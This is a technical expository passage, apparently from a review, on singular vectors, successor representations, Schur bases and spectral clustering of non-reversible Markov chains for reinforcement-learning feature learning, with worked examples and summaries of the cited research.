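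The left singular vectors of P are the eigenvectors of PPᵀ, whose entry (i, j) measures how much the next-state distributions of i and j overlap. The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of PᵀP, whose entries compare the columns of P in the same way. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore interprets the left singular vectors as grouping states by where they lead, and the right ones by where the agent comes from.

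In the five-state corridor, the singular vectors of P recover almost as little of the layout as its eigenvectors do. The largest singular value is √2. Its left vector is nonzero only at states 4 and 5, which both lead to state 5, and its right vector is nonzero only at state 5. The smallest singular value is 0, and its right vector is nonzero only at state 1, which no state leads to. The other three singular values all equal 1, so their vectors have no order.

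### The corridor seen through the successor representation

P and the successor representation (SR) have the same eigenvectors, but Lyle and Rowland warn that this does not carry over to singular vectors. Write the SR as FΣBᵀ, with left singular vectors fₖ and right ones bₖ. The value function is then

V = Σ σₖ (bₖᵀr) fₖ.

Each right singular vector describes a pattern in the reward, and the corresponding left singular vector describes the resulting pattern in the values. A critic estimates values, so its features should be compared with the left singular vectors.

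The left singular vectors of the SR are the eigenvectors of (I − γP)ᵀ(I − γP), because the inverse of this matrix is the SR times its own transpose. The smallest eigenvalue μ gives the largest singular value, 1/√μ. For the corridor, the matrix has

- 1, 1 + γ², …, 1 + γ², γ² + (1 − γ)² on its diagonal,
- −γ in every position next to the diagonal, and
- 0 everywhere else.

A tridiagonal matrix of this form has distinct eigenvalues, and its k-th eigenvector, counted from the smallest eigenvalue, changes sign k − 1 times along the line, like the modes of a vibrating string. The three leading left singular vectors of the SR with five states and γ = 0.9 are as follows.

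| Singular value | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1.67 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.47 | −0.91 |
| 0.89 | 0.85 | −0.24 | −1 | −0.37 | 0.77 |

Either of the first two singular vectors is enough to order the states, which no combination of the corridor's two eigenvectors can do. Unlike the symmetrised operator, this method doesn't need an artificial restart.

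The singular vectors do not recover the direction of travel. The tridiagonal matrix couples each state to both of its neighbours by the same −γ, so the only differences are at the two ends of the line. The leading vector rises towards state 5 because the agent stops there. An unbiased walker that stayed in state 5 after reaching it would also produce a rising vector.

As γ approaches 1, the matrix becomes (I − P)ᵀ(I − P), with 1, 2, …, 2, 1 on the diagonal and −1 beside it. This is the unnormalised Laplacian of an undirected line. Any deterministic policy in a deterministic environment also gives a Laplacian. Row i of I − P has 1 at state i and −1 at its successor, so the product is the Laplacian of the undirected graph that joins each state to its successor. Machado and colleagues use this algebra to obtain Laplacian eigenvectors from the singular vectors of a matrix of sampled transitions.

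The graph contains only the moves that the agent makes. In the empty 10 × 10 grid, the greedy agent goes right to the wall and then up, so its graph is a comb in which two vertically adjacent squares in the left-hand column are 19 steps apart. The singular vectors therefore describe the policy's routes, and an interpreter who read them as a map of the grid would see walls between the rows.

### Order and direction on the ring

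On the pure cycle (p = 1), P only shifts functions around the circle, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. All singular values of P therefore equal 1, and any orthonormal basis can serve as its right singular vectors. The SR is more informative because its singular values distinguish the constant function from the zero-sum plane. When P is normal, as it is here, the singular values of the SR are |1 − γλ|⁻¹. With three states and γ = 0.9, this gives 10 for the constant function and about 0.61 for both dimensions of the zero-sum plane.

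The difference is just as clear on the eight-state ring with p = 0.9. The singular values of P are the moduli |λ| of its eigenvalues, so the constant and alternating patterns tie. The SR's singular values are 10 for the constant pattern, 1.60 for the longest waves, 0.81 and 0.58 for the two shorter kinds, and 0.53 for the alternating pattern, which comes last.

Within each pair of waves, the phase of a left singular vector is arbitrary, so it can't show which way the agent drifts around the ring. But choosing a left vector fixes the matching right vector, and the shift between them shows the direction. At p = 0.9, the left wave for k = 1 peaks 1.2 states anticlockwise of the matching right wave, because a reward is worth most to an agent that is about to drift into it. At p = 0.1 the shift is the same size but clockwise, and at p = 0.5 there is none.

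An interpreter may be able to find both the left and right singular vectors in one network. If a critic predicts the whole SR and its features are the leading left singular vectors, its best last-layer weights are the right singular vectors multiplied by the singular values. The interpreter can then read the direction of drift from the weights, but not from the features. An ordinary critic has only a single output, so it lacks these weights.

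### When Monte Carlo features are eigenvectors

The leading left singular vectors of the SR matter for interpretation because they span the features a critic learns when it is trained by Monte Carlo to predict the whole SR, with all states weighted equally. Le Lan and colleagues also prove that if the critic later uses Monte Carlo regression to fit the values of an unknown reward, these features give the lowest error averaged over all rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

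An agent that can learn only a few predictions should use the leading right singular vectors as its training rewards, because the value function for each one is exactly the matching left singular vector. Le Lan and colleagues tested this as pre-training on a four-room grid and on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Of the four kinds of training reward they compared, this was one of the two that worked best.

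If P is symmetric, the left and right singular vectors of the SR are the eigenvectors, in the usual order from smooth to rough, because the eigenvalues 1/(1 − γλ) are all positive. If P is normal, the singular vectors are real functions in the same planes as the complex eigenvectors. For a reversible chain that visits some states more often than others, the singular vectors generally differ from the eigenvectors. The two agree if training weights errors in state i by πᵢ and scales the reward for state j by 1/√πⱼ. These factors turn the SR into the symmetric matrix (I − γK)⁻¹, where K is the matrix from the proof that reversible chains have real eigenvalues. A mismatch between Monte Carlo features and eigenvectors therefore does not prove that the environment is non-reversible.

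### Agents that predict their own features

Some agents learn features without reward by predicting their own features at the next step. A matrix Q maps the features of state s to a prediction, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the features of the next state s′. Constant features make the prediction perfect, so the error can reach zero without the agent learning anything useful.

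Tang and colleagues explain why this need not happen. Suppose that Q is always the best predictor for the current features, and that training, as in TD learning, treats the target as a constant. Orthonormal columns then stay orthonormal, as they do in TD learning when the weights are always at their best values. In their simulations, the columns began to line up when either condition failed. With all states sampled equally, the features follow

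dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ)PΦQᵀ, where Q = ΦᵀPΦ.

The first factor also appears in the equation for TD learning, but here the last one is Qᵀ. To follow what the features learn, Tang and colleagues define the trace objective Tr(QᵀQ), the sum of the squared entries of Q. They prove that it never falls if P is symmetric:

1. Its rate of change is 4 Tr(Aᵀ(I − ΦΦᵀ)A), with A = PΦQᵀ. This step uses the symmetry of P.
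2. I − ΦΦᵀ is an orthogonal projection, so the trace cannot be negative.

The objective is largest when the features span the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, so self-prediction has no built-in preference for smooth patterns. On the four-state line, two features that span the constant and the end-to-end pattern (eigenvalue 0.707) score the same as two that span the constant and the pattern that flips sign at every step (eigenvalue −0.707).

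The objective can rise without reaching its maximum. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature and two states that the agent swaps with probability 0.9, which gives eigenvalues 1 and −0.8. They write that a feature starting near the alternating eigenvector ends up at a mixture of the two eigenvectors for which Q = 0. Their theorem rules this out, because the objective would fall from about 0.64 to 0. According to the equation of motion, the feature settles on the alternating eigenvector. This strengthens their point that even in a symmetric chain, self-prediction can get stuck on a pattern that contains no information about slow structure.

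If P is not symmetric, step 1 fails and the objective can fall. Tang and colleagues simulated 100 random chains, by default with 20 states and two features. They built each chain by mixing a random permutation with a random matrix whose rows and columns sum to one. The objective usually rose well above its starting value, though not always steadily and not necessarily to the maximum. In some chains it improved very slowly.

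They also designed a three-state chain on which learning almost stalls:

| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| From 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| From 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

States 1 and 2 lead to the same next states, so (1, 1, 0) is a left singular vector of P. The agent reaches states 2 and 3 from the same states, so the corresponding right singular vector is (0, 1, 1). Tang and colleagues attribute the stall to the difference between these two vectors, because one set of features has to compromise between them. The eigenvalues 1, −½ and 0 are all real, so rotation is not the cause.

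The example is less clear-cut than it looks because its singular values are 1, 1 and 0. Since the largest value is repeated, (1, 1, 0) is only one of many leading left singular vectors. The constant function, paired with itself, is another, so a single constant feature could get a perfect score. With two features, using the same set on both sides limits the best possible score to 78% of what separate left and right features can reach.

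As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose learning two sets of features, Φ and Φ̃. Φ predicts Φ̃ one step ahead, and Φ̃ predicts Φ one step back. The new objective is the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀPΦ̃. It never falls during learning, even if P is not symmetric, and it is largest at the leading pairs of singular vectors of P.

This theorem assumes that P is doubly stochastic, meaning that its rows and columns all sum to one. Since training samples all states equally, this amounts to a uniform stationary distribution. The assumption is much weaker than symmetry and holds for the biased ring at every p, but it excludes the corridor, the four-square room and almost any agent that prefers some states to others.

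The theorem also concerns the singular vectors of P rather than those of the SR. On the pure cycle, all singular values of P are 1, so any orthonormal features Φ reach the maximum if Φ̃ spans the same functions shifted by one step. Training could therefore stop at features that contain no information about the cycle.

Researchers still use the simpler version with one set of features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the features orthogonal, so preventing collapse does not depend on an ideal predictor. Its comparisons favour this combination when the data cover little of the state space.

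### Guarantees for value functions

The case for singular vectors is strongest when the aim is to approximate values. Behzadian, Gharatappeh and Petrik (2019), in *Fast Feature Selection for Linear Value Function Approximation*, use the k leading left singular vectors of P as features and add the reward vector as one more. Let V̂ be the value function that TD learning settles on with these features. Its Bellman error, the amount by which V̂ fails to equal r + γPV̂, satisfies

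‖r + γPV̂ − V̂‖ ≤ γσₖ₊₁‖V̂‖.

Behzadian and colleagues state the bound in terms of the weights, but this form is easier to prove. V̂ is the projection of r + γPV̂ onto the features, so the error is the part of r + γPV̂ outside their span. The reward r lies inside the span, and the part of PV̂ outside the first k left singular vectors has length at most σₖ₊₁‖V̂‖.

If P has rank k, the error is zero. Behzadian and colleagues point out that the leading eigenvectors don't guarantee this. They tested both on random chains with 100 states and rank 40, with γ = 0.95. The singular vectors had zero error with 40 or more features and generally did better than the eigenvectors. The functions r, Pr, P²r and so on did better still when there were few features, but became numerically unstable as their number grew.

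If a matrix of rank k is diagonalisable, as a random one almost always is, its k eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span the same space as the k left singular vectors. Any disadvantage of eigenvectors at 40 features must then come from how the experimenters chose or computed them. They sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, which, taken literally, puts 60 useless zeros ahead of the negative ones. Reordering cannot help when a matrix has too few eigenvectors, as in the five-state corridor, which has rank 4 but only one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue.

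Few environments have low rank, and the bound is weak for those that don't. In the corridor, σₖ₊₁ stays at 1 until the features include all but one of the left singular vectors of P. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) derives a more useful guarantee from the SR. Since V is the SR times r, the best approximation to V with the k leading left singular vectors of the SR has an error of at most σₖ₊₁‖r‖, where σₖ₊₁ is now a singular value of the SR. The worst reward is bₖ₊₁, the first right singular vector left out. No other choice of k features has a smaller worst-case error.

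In the five-state corridor with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in the last state, the value function has a Euclidean norm of 18.5. Approximating it with two left singular vectors of the SR leaves an error of norm 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the two eigenvectors of P.

Le Lan and colleagues also show that when P is symmetric, the singular values of the SR lie between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ), or between 0.53 and 10 for γ = 0.9. The corridor's largest singular value is 18.6, so these bounds do not hold in general. Non-reversible chains can amplify a reward more because many states may lead to the same rewarding state.

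Features that can approximate the values well may still generalise poorly if the agent has seen only some of the states. Le Lan and colleagues define the effective dimension of a set of features as the number of states times the largest squared length of any single-state indicator after projection onto the features' span. It ranges from the number of features to the number of states, and the agent needs more samples when it is high. A 20 × 20 grid and the same grid with its edges joined have almost identical singular values, but with 300 sampled states, the value estimates generalised clearly better when the edges were joined.

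For an unbiased ring, Le Lan and colleagues calculate that k features have the ideal effective dimension, k. The calculation uses complex Fourier waves, so the result also holds for biased rings, which have the same waves. Real features reach this ideal only if they include both the cosine and the sine wave of each pair. For example, the constant and a single cosine wave have an effective dimension of 3 rather than 2 when a state lies at the wave's peak. Their test environments were all random walks on undirected graphs, so the experiments do not show how well the features generalise in non-reversible chains.

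All these guarantees depend on how quickly the singular values fall. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out that the successor measure, a rescaled SR over pairs of states and actions, always has full rank. Leaving out any singular vectors therefore introduces error for some rewards.

*Shift Before You Learn* (2025) reduces the loss by discarding the first few steps of each prediction. On the four-state line with γ = 0.9, the singular values of the SR are 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61. Removing the visit to the present state changes them to 10, 1.94, 0.43 and 0, ignoring a common factor of γ, so one pattern drops out. In goal-reaching tests, agents with a limited number of features did best with a non-zero shift. The benefit depends on local mixing, meaning that the agent's position soon stops depending on exactly where it started within a region. On the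 pure cycle, its position always depends on where it started, and no shift changes the relative size of the singular values.

### States that behave alike

A small error in the values does not guarantee a readable map. Nilsson Jacobi (2008), in *A robust spectral method for finding lumpings and meta stable states*, objects that singular vectors can separate states that belong together. A lumping divides the states into groups such that all members of a group have the same probability of moving to each group. An observer who sees only the groups then still sees a Markov chain. His example is

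| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 | ¾ | 0 | ¼ |
| From 2 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| From 3 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

States 1 and 2 form a group because the agent moves from either one to state 3 with probability ¼. The eigenvector (−1, −1, 2), with eigenvalue ¼, has the same value on both states. In general, a diagonalisable chain can be lumped into K groups exactly when K of its right eigenvectors are constant within each group.

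The singular values of P are 1, 0.68 and 0.18. The first left singular vector is constant, and the second is proportional to (1, −0.27, −0.73). The second vector puts state 2 closer to state 3 than to state 1, so grouping the states by sign would wrongly put states 2 and 3 together. This happens because PPᵀ compares next states one by one. The agent mostly stays put from state 1 but usually ends up in state 2 or 3 from state 2, and PPᵀ does not account for states 1 and 2 being interchangeable as destinations. The SR has the same problem. With γ = 0.9, its second left singular vector is proportional to (1, −0.38, −0.62).

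In the same example, the remaining eigenvector, (1, 0, −1), has eigenvalue ½, so it ranks above the one that shows the group. TD learning with two features would therefore favour the constant and (1, 0, −1), and would also miss the group. Nilsson Jacobi notes that the eigenvectors of a lumping need not stand out in the spectrum unless the agent rarely moves between groups.

For groups that the agent rarely leaves, Nilsson Jacobi's alternative is closer to singular vectors than his objection suggests. He looks for functions f with Pf ≈ λf for a chosen number λ, which are the eigenvectors of (P − λI)ᵀ(P − λI) with the smallest eigenvalues. If λ = 1/γ, this matrix is proportional to (I − γP)ᵀ(I − γP), so its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of the SR. He uses λ = 1, the limit of 1/γ as γ approaches 1.

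He tested this method on random non-reversible chains of 200 states with a few noisy blocks, using 100 chains at each noise level. He measured how long the agent stayed within the groups each method found. His method tolerated more noise than the eigenvectors of P, the singular vectors of P and a method based on symmetrising. When the blocks had almost disappeared, it was the only one that still beat random grouping. This is good evidence for using the singular vectors of the SR, rather than those of P, to find rooms. For a group like the one in his example, an interpreter would have to set λ to ¼ and could not get that number from the singular values.

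## What does a Schur basis recover, and can it find clusters and cycles?

Singular vectors are real and orthogonal, but the functions they build do not generally form a subspace that P maps into itself. A Schur basis is real and orthogonal and also keeps the invariant subspaces. Issai Schur proved in 1909 that every square matrix has a factorisation P = UTU\*, where U has orthonormal columns, U\* is its conjugate transpose, and T is upper triangular with the eigenvalues of P on its diagonal. If some eigenvalues are complex, U and T are complex too. The real version is

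P = QTQᵀ,

where the columns q₁, q₂, … of Q are real and orthonormal and T is block upper triangular. Each real eigenvalue occupies one place on the diagonal of T, and each complex pair occupies a 2×2 block.

Because the entries below the diagonal blocks are zero, P maps each vector to a combination of itself, the vectors before it and, in a 2×2 block, its partner. The first k vectors therefore span an invariant subspace, as long as stopping at k does not split a 2×2 block. Each of these subspaces contains all the smaller ones.

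The basis exists even when P is defective, because each step of its construction needs only one eigenvector. The first step takes a real eigenvector, or the real and imaginary parts of a complex one, makes these vectors orthonormal, and extends them to an orthonormal basis of all functions on the states. In this basis, the matrix of P has zeros below its first block, because P maps the span of the chosen vectors into itself. The lower right block is a smaller real matrix, which also has an eigenvector, so the step can be repeated until no block is left.

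### Order and blocks

As Röhl and colleagues point out, the real Schur decomposition is not unique. The eigenvalues can appear on the diagonal in any order, and the order affects the vectors. Nilsson Jacobi's three-state chain from the previous section, in which states 1 and 2 form a group, has the eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), with eigenvalues 1, ½ and ¼. In that order, the Schur vectors, up to scale, are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). The last is not an eigenvector, because P maps it to ¼ of itself plus ¾ of (1, 0, −1). With the order 1, ¼, ½, the vectors are (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), and the second shows the group because its entries for states 1 and 2 are equal. An interpreter who keeps only the first two Schur vectors will therefore see the group with the second order but miss it with the first.

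On the eight-state ring with p = 0.9, the constant can come first, followed by the cosine and sine waves for k = 1. Their block in T is

| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.707 | 0.566 |
| Sine | −0.566 | 0.707 |

A critic whose two features were the constant and the cosine would split this block by leaving out the sine. P would move the cosine partly into the sine, which is what makes TD features rotate.

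The same waves are Schur vectors of the ring with p = 0.1, but the signs of the two ±0.566 entries in T are swapped. You therefore need T as well as the vectors to tell which way the agent drifts.

### The corridor, one state at a time

In the five-state corridor, the eigenvalues are 1 and four zeros. With the constant first, the Schur vectors, up to scale, are as follows.

| Vector | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
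|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q₂ | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| q₃ | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| q₄ | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| q₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first two Schur vectors separate state 1 from the rest, the first three also separate state 2, and so on. These nested subspaces recover the order of the states and the direction of travel, which the singular vectors of the successor representation (SR) do not show. The Schur basis also requires no artificial restart.

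Once the constant comes first, only one sequence is possible here, because the repeated eigenvalue has only one eigenvector. In the empty 10 × 10 grid with the greedy agent, the repeated eigenvalue has ten eigenvectors, so a Schur basis can go through the squares column by column or finish most of one row before starting the next, and both orders are equally valid.

The corridor also shows the main weakness of the Schur basis for approximating values, which is that its first features represent the states furthest from the goal. With a reward of 1 in the last state and γ = 0.9, the best approximation has an error of norm 2.0 with two Schur vectors, 1.3 with three and 0.7 with four. With two left singular vectors of the SR, the error is 0.04.

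### Orthogonal iteration

Orthogonal iteration finds the leading vectors without computing the whole decomposition:

1. Start with d random functions as the columns of a matrix Φ.
2. Replace Φ by PΦ, the average of each function one step later.
3. Make the columns orthonormal again without changing their span.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the span stops changing.

Without step 3, all columns would drift towards the constant function. The span of the columns converges to the invariant subspace for the d eigenvalues of largest modulus if |λ_d| > |λ_{d+1}|. The error is multiplied by about |λ_{d+1}/λ_d| each round.

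The method ranks eigenvalues by modulus. On the eight-state ring with p = 0.9, it therefore converges to the constant and the alternating pattern when it learns two features. It does not converge with three, because four waves tie for third place. Replacing P with (I + P)/2, which describes an agent that stays put half the time, gives the smooth waves instead. The invariant subspaces are the same, but the alternating pattern now has eigenvalue 0, while the longest waves have eigenvalues of modulus 0.90.

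The method fails differently on the corridor. Starting from three functions on five states, it reaches exactly the span of q₁, q₂ and q₃ after two rounds. The third round maps this span onto only two dimensions, so step 3 no longer has three linearly independent columns.

### Learning from another policy's data

Schur bases entered reinforcement learning as a remedy for instability. An agent learns off-policy when its critic evaluates one policy using transitions that a different policy collected. Suppose that the features are fixed and TD learning changes only the weights w. On average, they then follow

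dw/dt = ΦᵀΞr − Aw, where A = ΦᵀΞ(I − γP)Φ

and the diagonal matrix Ξ contains the share of the data that starts in each state. The weights converge from every starting point if and only if all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts. When the data come from the evaluated policy's own stationary distribution, any linearly independent features satisfy this. With off-policy data, the weights can grow without limit.

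Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that orthonormal features spanning an invariant subspace are always stable. Orthonormal here means that ΦᵀΞΦ = I, with each state weighted by its share of the data. Invariance means that PΦ = ΦT for some small matrix T whose eigenvalues are also eigenvalues of P. Substituting both into A gives A = I − γT, which has an eigenvalue 1 − γλ for each eigenvalue λ of T. The real parts of these eigenvalues are at least 1 − γ because |λ| ≤ 1.

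Stability depends on the basis being orthonormal as well as on its span. Other mixtures of the same features represent the same value functions, but they change the eigenvalues of A and can make it unstable. Ghosh and Bellemare attribute Leemon Baird's classic 1995 example of divergence to this effect.

Singular vectors have no such guarantee. In a chain of two states, state 2 leads only to itself, and state 1 leads to either state with probability ½. The leading left singular vector of P is (0.53, 0.85). Suppose this is the critic's only feature, with equal amounts of data from both states, no reward and γ = 0.95. With a positive weight w, the critic predicts 0.53w for state 1, but the target is 0.95 times the average of both predictions, or 0.65w. For state 2, the prediction is 0.85w and the target is 0.81w. Updates from state 1 raise w more than updates from state 2 lower it (A ≈ −0.016),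 so w grows forever although the true values are zero.

Ghosh and Bellemare state that singular vectors of P are stable exactly when the corresponding low-rank approximation of P has no eigenvalue of modulus 1/γ or more. Their general criterion depends only on the real parts of the eigenvalues, so this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

They also consider features from a symmetrised matrix built with the data weights Ξ instead of the stationary distribution. Off-policy, some of its eigenvalues can exceed 1/γ. The "safe" Laplacian representation drops the eigenvectors for these eigenvalues, and the remaining features are stable however an agent mixes them. But it drops the leading eigenvectors. In the two-state chain, the symmetrised matrix has eigenvalues 1.10 and 0.40. The first exceeds 1/γ, which is 1.05, so the only remaining feature is (0.92, −0.38), which cannot give both states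 a positive value.

Features can be stable even if their span is only approximately invariant under P. Ghosh and Bellemare show that orthonormal features are stable if applying P to any function in their span moves it out of the span by at most (1 − γ)/(γκ) times its length, where κ is the eigenvector condition number. They call this bound quite stringent. For γ = 0.99, the limit is about 1% of the function's length when the eigenvectors are orthogonal and 0.01% when κ = 100.

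### The four-room tests

Ghosh and Bellemare compared these representations in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, treating each state-action pair as a state of the chain. The evaluated policy took the best action towards the top right corner 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The data came from a uniformly random policy run in 50-step episodes starting in the bottom left room, so they covered the area near the goal poorly. The discount factor was 0.99.

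With the exact P, singular vectors of the SR approximated the values well but were unstable for most small numbers of features. Schur features were stable and had a low error. The Laplacian was also stable, but it lost accuracy that extra features could not recover. The functions r, Pr, P²r and so on were often unstable, and orthogonalising them made them much more stable even though the span was the same. Ghosh and Bellemare consider the orthogonalised version even better than the Schur basis when the reward is known. In the corridor with a reward in the last state, these functions separate the states starting from the goal and working backwards, whereas the Schur basis starts from the other end.

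The ranking changed when Ghosh and Bellemare estimated P from samples. The Schur features needed about ten times as much data as the singular vectors or the symmetrised eigenvectors to reach similar accuracy. Part of this gap may come from how Ghosh and Bellemare filled in missing data. If an action was never sampled in a state, they assumed that the action left the agent in place. When the missing action was the policy's most likely action, this assumption created a false trap, and traps produce slow patterns, which come first in a Schur basis.

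They also trained a neural network to find the features. It had one hidden layer of 21 linear units, whose values served as the features. The network learned to predict the features that a frozen copy of itself assigned to the next state and action. To make this prediction, the hidden layer must span P times the frozen features, so each update of the copy amounts to one round of orthogonal iteration. The self-predicting agents of the previous section have a target that changes with every training step, and their convergence proof needs a symmetric P. Freezing the target removes that requirement.

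The learned features were stable and approximately invariant, which is a weaker result than finding the leading Schur vectors. Ghosh and Bellemare updated the copy every 10,000 steps and trained for 100,000, so there were only about ten rounds. If the first eigenvalue left out had 0.95 times the modulus of the last one kept, ten rounds would leave 60% of the initial error.

### Why invariant subspaces are hard to estimate

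Ghosh and Bellemare explain the extra data by the fact, known in numerical linear algebra, that invariant subspaces of non-symmetric matrices are more sensitive to errors. Using orthonormal vectors makes the calculation accurate for a given matrix but does not remove this sensitivity, because a slightly different matrix may have very different subspaces.

A variant of the corridor shows how severe this can be. An agent in state 0 leaves with probability ½ at each step, then passes through states 1 to 10 and stops at the goal, state 11. The eigenvalues are 1, ½ and ten zeros, and the first two Schur vectors have the same span as the constant vector and the indicator of state 0. The gap of ½ between the kept and omitted eigenvalues looks large.

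If the goal now returns the agent to state 0 with a small probability δ, the eigenvector f for λ ≈ ½ must take a value of about −2δ at the goal. Along the corridor f(j + 1) = λf(j), so the magnitude of f doubles with every step back from the goal and reaches about 2,000δ in state 1. When δ is one in 100,000, the subspace turns by about 1.5°, nearly a thousand times as far as an error of this size could turn a subspace of a symmetric matrix with the same gap. When δ is one in a thousand, P no longer has a real eigenvalue between 0 and 1, so the separate waiting pattern no longer exists.

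### From eigenvectors to overlapping groups

Applied mathematicians who study molecules have worked with non-reversible chains for years. They simulate a molecule, divide its configurations into many small states, estimate P, and look for a few groups of states that describe the slow behaviour. A standard tool for reversible chains is Robust Perron Cluster Analysis (PCCA+). It takes the m leading eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix X, so each state has a row of m numbers. If the process rarely leaves a group, the eigenvectors are almost constant on it, and the rows for its states gather around one of m corner points. For three groups, the corners form a triangle, and states between groups lie inside it or along its edges.

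PCCA+ then looks for an invertible matrix A such that the entries of

χ = XA

are non-negative and every row sums to one. Entry (i, j) is the degree to which state i belongs to group j. Many matrices A satisfy these conditions, and PCCA+ picks one that makes the memberships as close to 0 or 1 as possible.

The algebra never uses the fact that the columns of X are eigenvectors. It needs only an invariant span, PX = XT, which gives

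Pχ = χP_c, with P_c = A⁻¹TA.

The small matrix P_c has exactly the selected eigenvalues of P, and it predicts expected memberships any number of steps ahead without error. Generalised PCCA+ (G-PCCA; Weber and Fackeldey, 2015) therefore replaces the eigenvectors with real Schur vectors. It does not require every state to have a positive stationary probability, so it can handle chains with transient states, for which the symmetrised operator does not exist. Fackeldey, Sikorski and Weber report in *Spectral Clustering for Non-Reversible Markov Chains* that it can also find cycles and sinks, and they apply it to eye-movement recordings. pyGPCCA implements G-PCCA for molecular and cellular kinetics, and CellRank, a cell biology package, computes a Schur decomposition, groups of cells and terminal states.

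When P is diagonalisable, a simpler method gives the same result. *Spectral clustering of Markov chain transition matrices with complex eigenvalues* (Frank, Sikorski and Röblitz, 2022) replaces each complex pair of eigenvectors with its real and imaginary parts. These span the same subspace as the Schur vectors, so the optimisation problem has the same solutions, although a local search may reach different optima from the two bases.

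One of their examples has six states in three tightly linked pairs. Its leading eigenvalues are 1 and 0.9557 ± 0.0177i. The method recovers the pairs, and P_c describes a biased ring of three groups, with probability 0.9705 of staying in the same group, 0.0250 of moving one way round and 0.0046 of moving the other way. The imaginary part is small because the process rarely changes groups, but when it does, it goes one way more than five times as often as the other.

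### Slow groups and fast cycles

In *Finding dominant structures of nonreversible Markov processes*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Weber and Schütte (2015) look for both groups where the process stays for a long time and cycles of groups, in which it moves from each group to the next with high probability. For a perfect cycle, P_c only permutes the groups, so all its eigenvalues have modulus 1. They therefore sort the Schur vectors by the modulus of the eigenvalues, because sorting by real part would put many cycles far down the list.

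They followed the change from slow groups to a cycle in a chain of five states. At first the chain was reversible, and the process tended to stay in whichever of states 3, 4 and 5 it had reached. They then gradually added a one-way cycle through these three states. G-PCCA placed the centres of its three groups at states 3, 4 and 5 throughout, but P_c changed from nearly the identity matrix to nearly a permutation matrix. An interpreter who looked only at the group memberships could not tell whether the agent stays in a group or passes through it.

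Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also analysed a particle with momentum in a landscape with two wells. They divided position and momentum into 342 boxes and kept nine Schur vectors, which gave nine groups of boxes. The particle lingered in three of the groups, two at low momentum near the bottoms of the wells and one at high energy. The other six formed two cycles of three groups, one in each well, which the particle followed as it oscillated. A map of positions alone would not show these cycles. Control tasks that include velocity in the state have the same kind of structure.

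In *Optimal data-driven estimation of generalized Markov state models for non-equilibrium dynamics*, Koltai, Wu and colleagues (2018) give the clearest case of reading a layout from complex eigenvectors. They simulated a particle in a landscape with seven wells evenly spaced around a circle and added a force that pushed it clockwise. They divided the plane into small squares, 683 of which contained enough data to use, and estimated the transition probabilities over one unit of time. The seventh singular value of the estimate was 0.383 and the eighth was 0.052, so they kept seven dimensions. The eigenvalues of the reduced model were 0.998 and three complex pairs, the slowest-decaying of which was 0.803 ± 0.261i.

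They then described each square by the real and imaginary parts of its entries in all seven eigenvectors and grouped the squares with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This produced seven sets that the particle visits in a circle. The particle stays in its current set with probability 0.62, moves one set clockwise with probability 0.29, two sets clockwise with probability 0.06, and one set anticlockwise with probability below 0.001. The eigenvalues of this seven-state chain were within 1% of those of the full estimate.

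The arbitrary phase of complex eigenvectors doesn't affect this method. Multiplying an eigenvector by e^(iα) rotates all its entries by the same angle, which doesn't change the distances between squares, and k-means depends only on those distances.

### Groups of interchangeable states

Nilsson Jacobi finds lumpings using the symmetric matrix (P − λI)ᵀ(P − λI), described in the previous section. He takes several of its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, represents each state by its entries in them, and groups the states with k-means. Koltai and colleagues apply k-means to the eigenvectors of P in the same way.

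For lumpings other than groups that the agent rarely leaves, the right λ is not known in advance. Nilsson Jacobi therefore draws two to five values of λ at random from the unit disc in the complex plane, clusters the states, checks how closely the states in each group agree in their transition probabilities, and repeats this ten times. This takes about 15 times as long as using the eigenvectors of P directly. On random chains of 200 states with moderate noise, his method found better groups than the eigenvectors or singular vectors of P did. A method that moved states between groups without using eigenvectors did about as well.

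### Rare cycles

A cycle can be important even if the process seldom completes it. A catalyst, for example, may spend nearly all its time in a few stable shapes and only occasionally move from one to the next, always in the same order. The eigenvalues of such a chain lie close to the real axis, so methods that look for strong rotation will miss the cycle. Beckenbach, Eifler and colleagues search for it without computing eigenvalues in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Cycle Detection in Non-reversible Markov Processes* (2016). They divide the states into m groups in a circular order and maximise the net probability flow from each group to the next. A small bonus for transitions within a group keeps related states together. The method needs at least three groups because the flows between two groups always balance.

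In simulated landscapes with three, four and six wells and a weak drift, their method recovered the wells and the direction of the drift. It was also tested on a model of three genes that repress one another in a ring. The groups it found there had a total net flow of 0.139, against 0.016 for G-PCCA. Each group corresponded to high activity of one gene, while the G-PCCA groups were harder to interpret.

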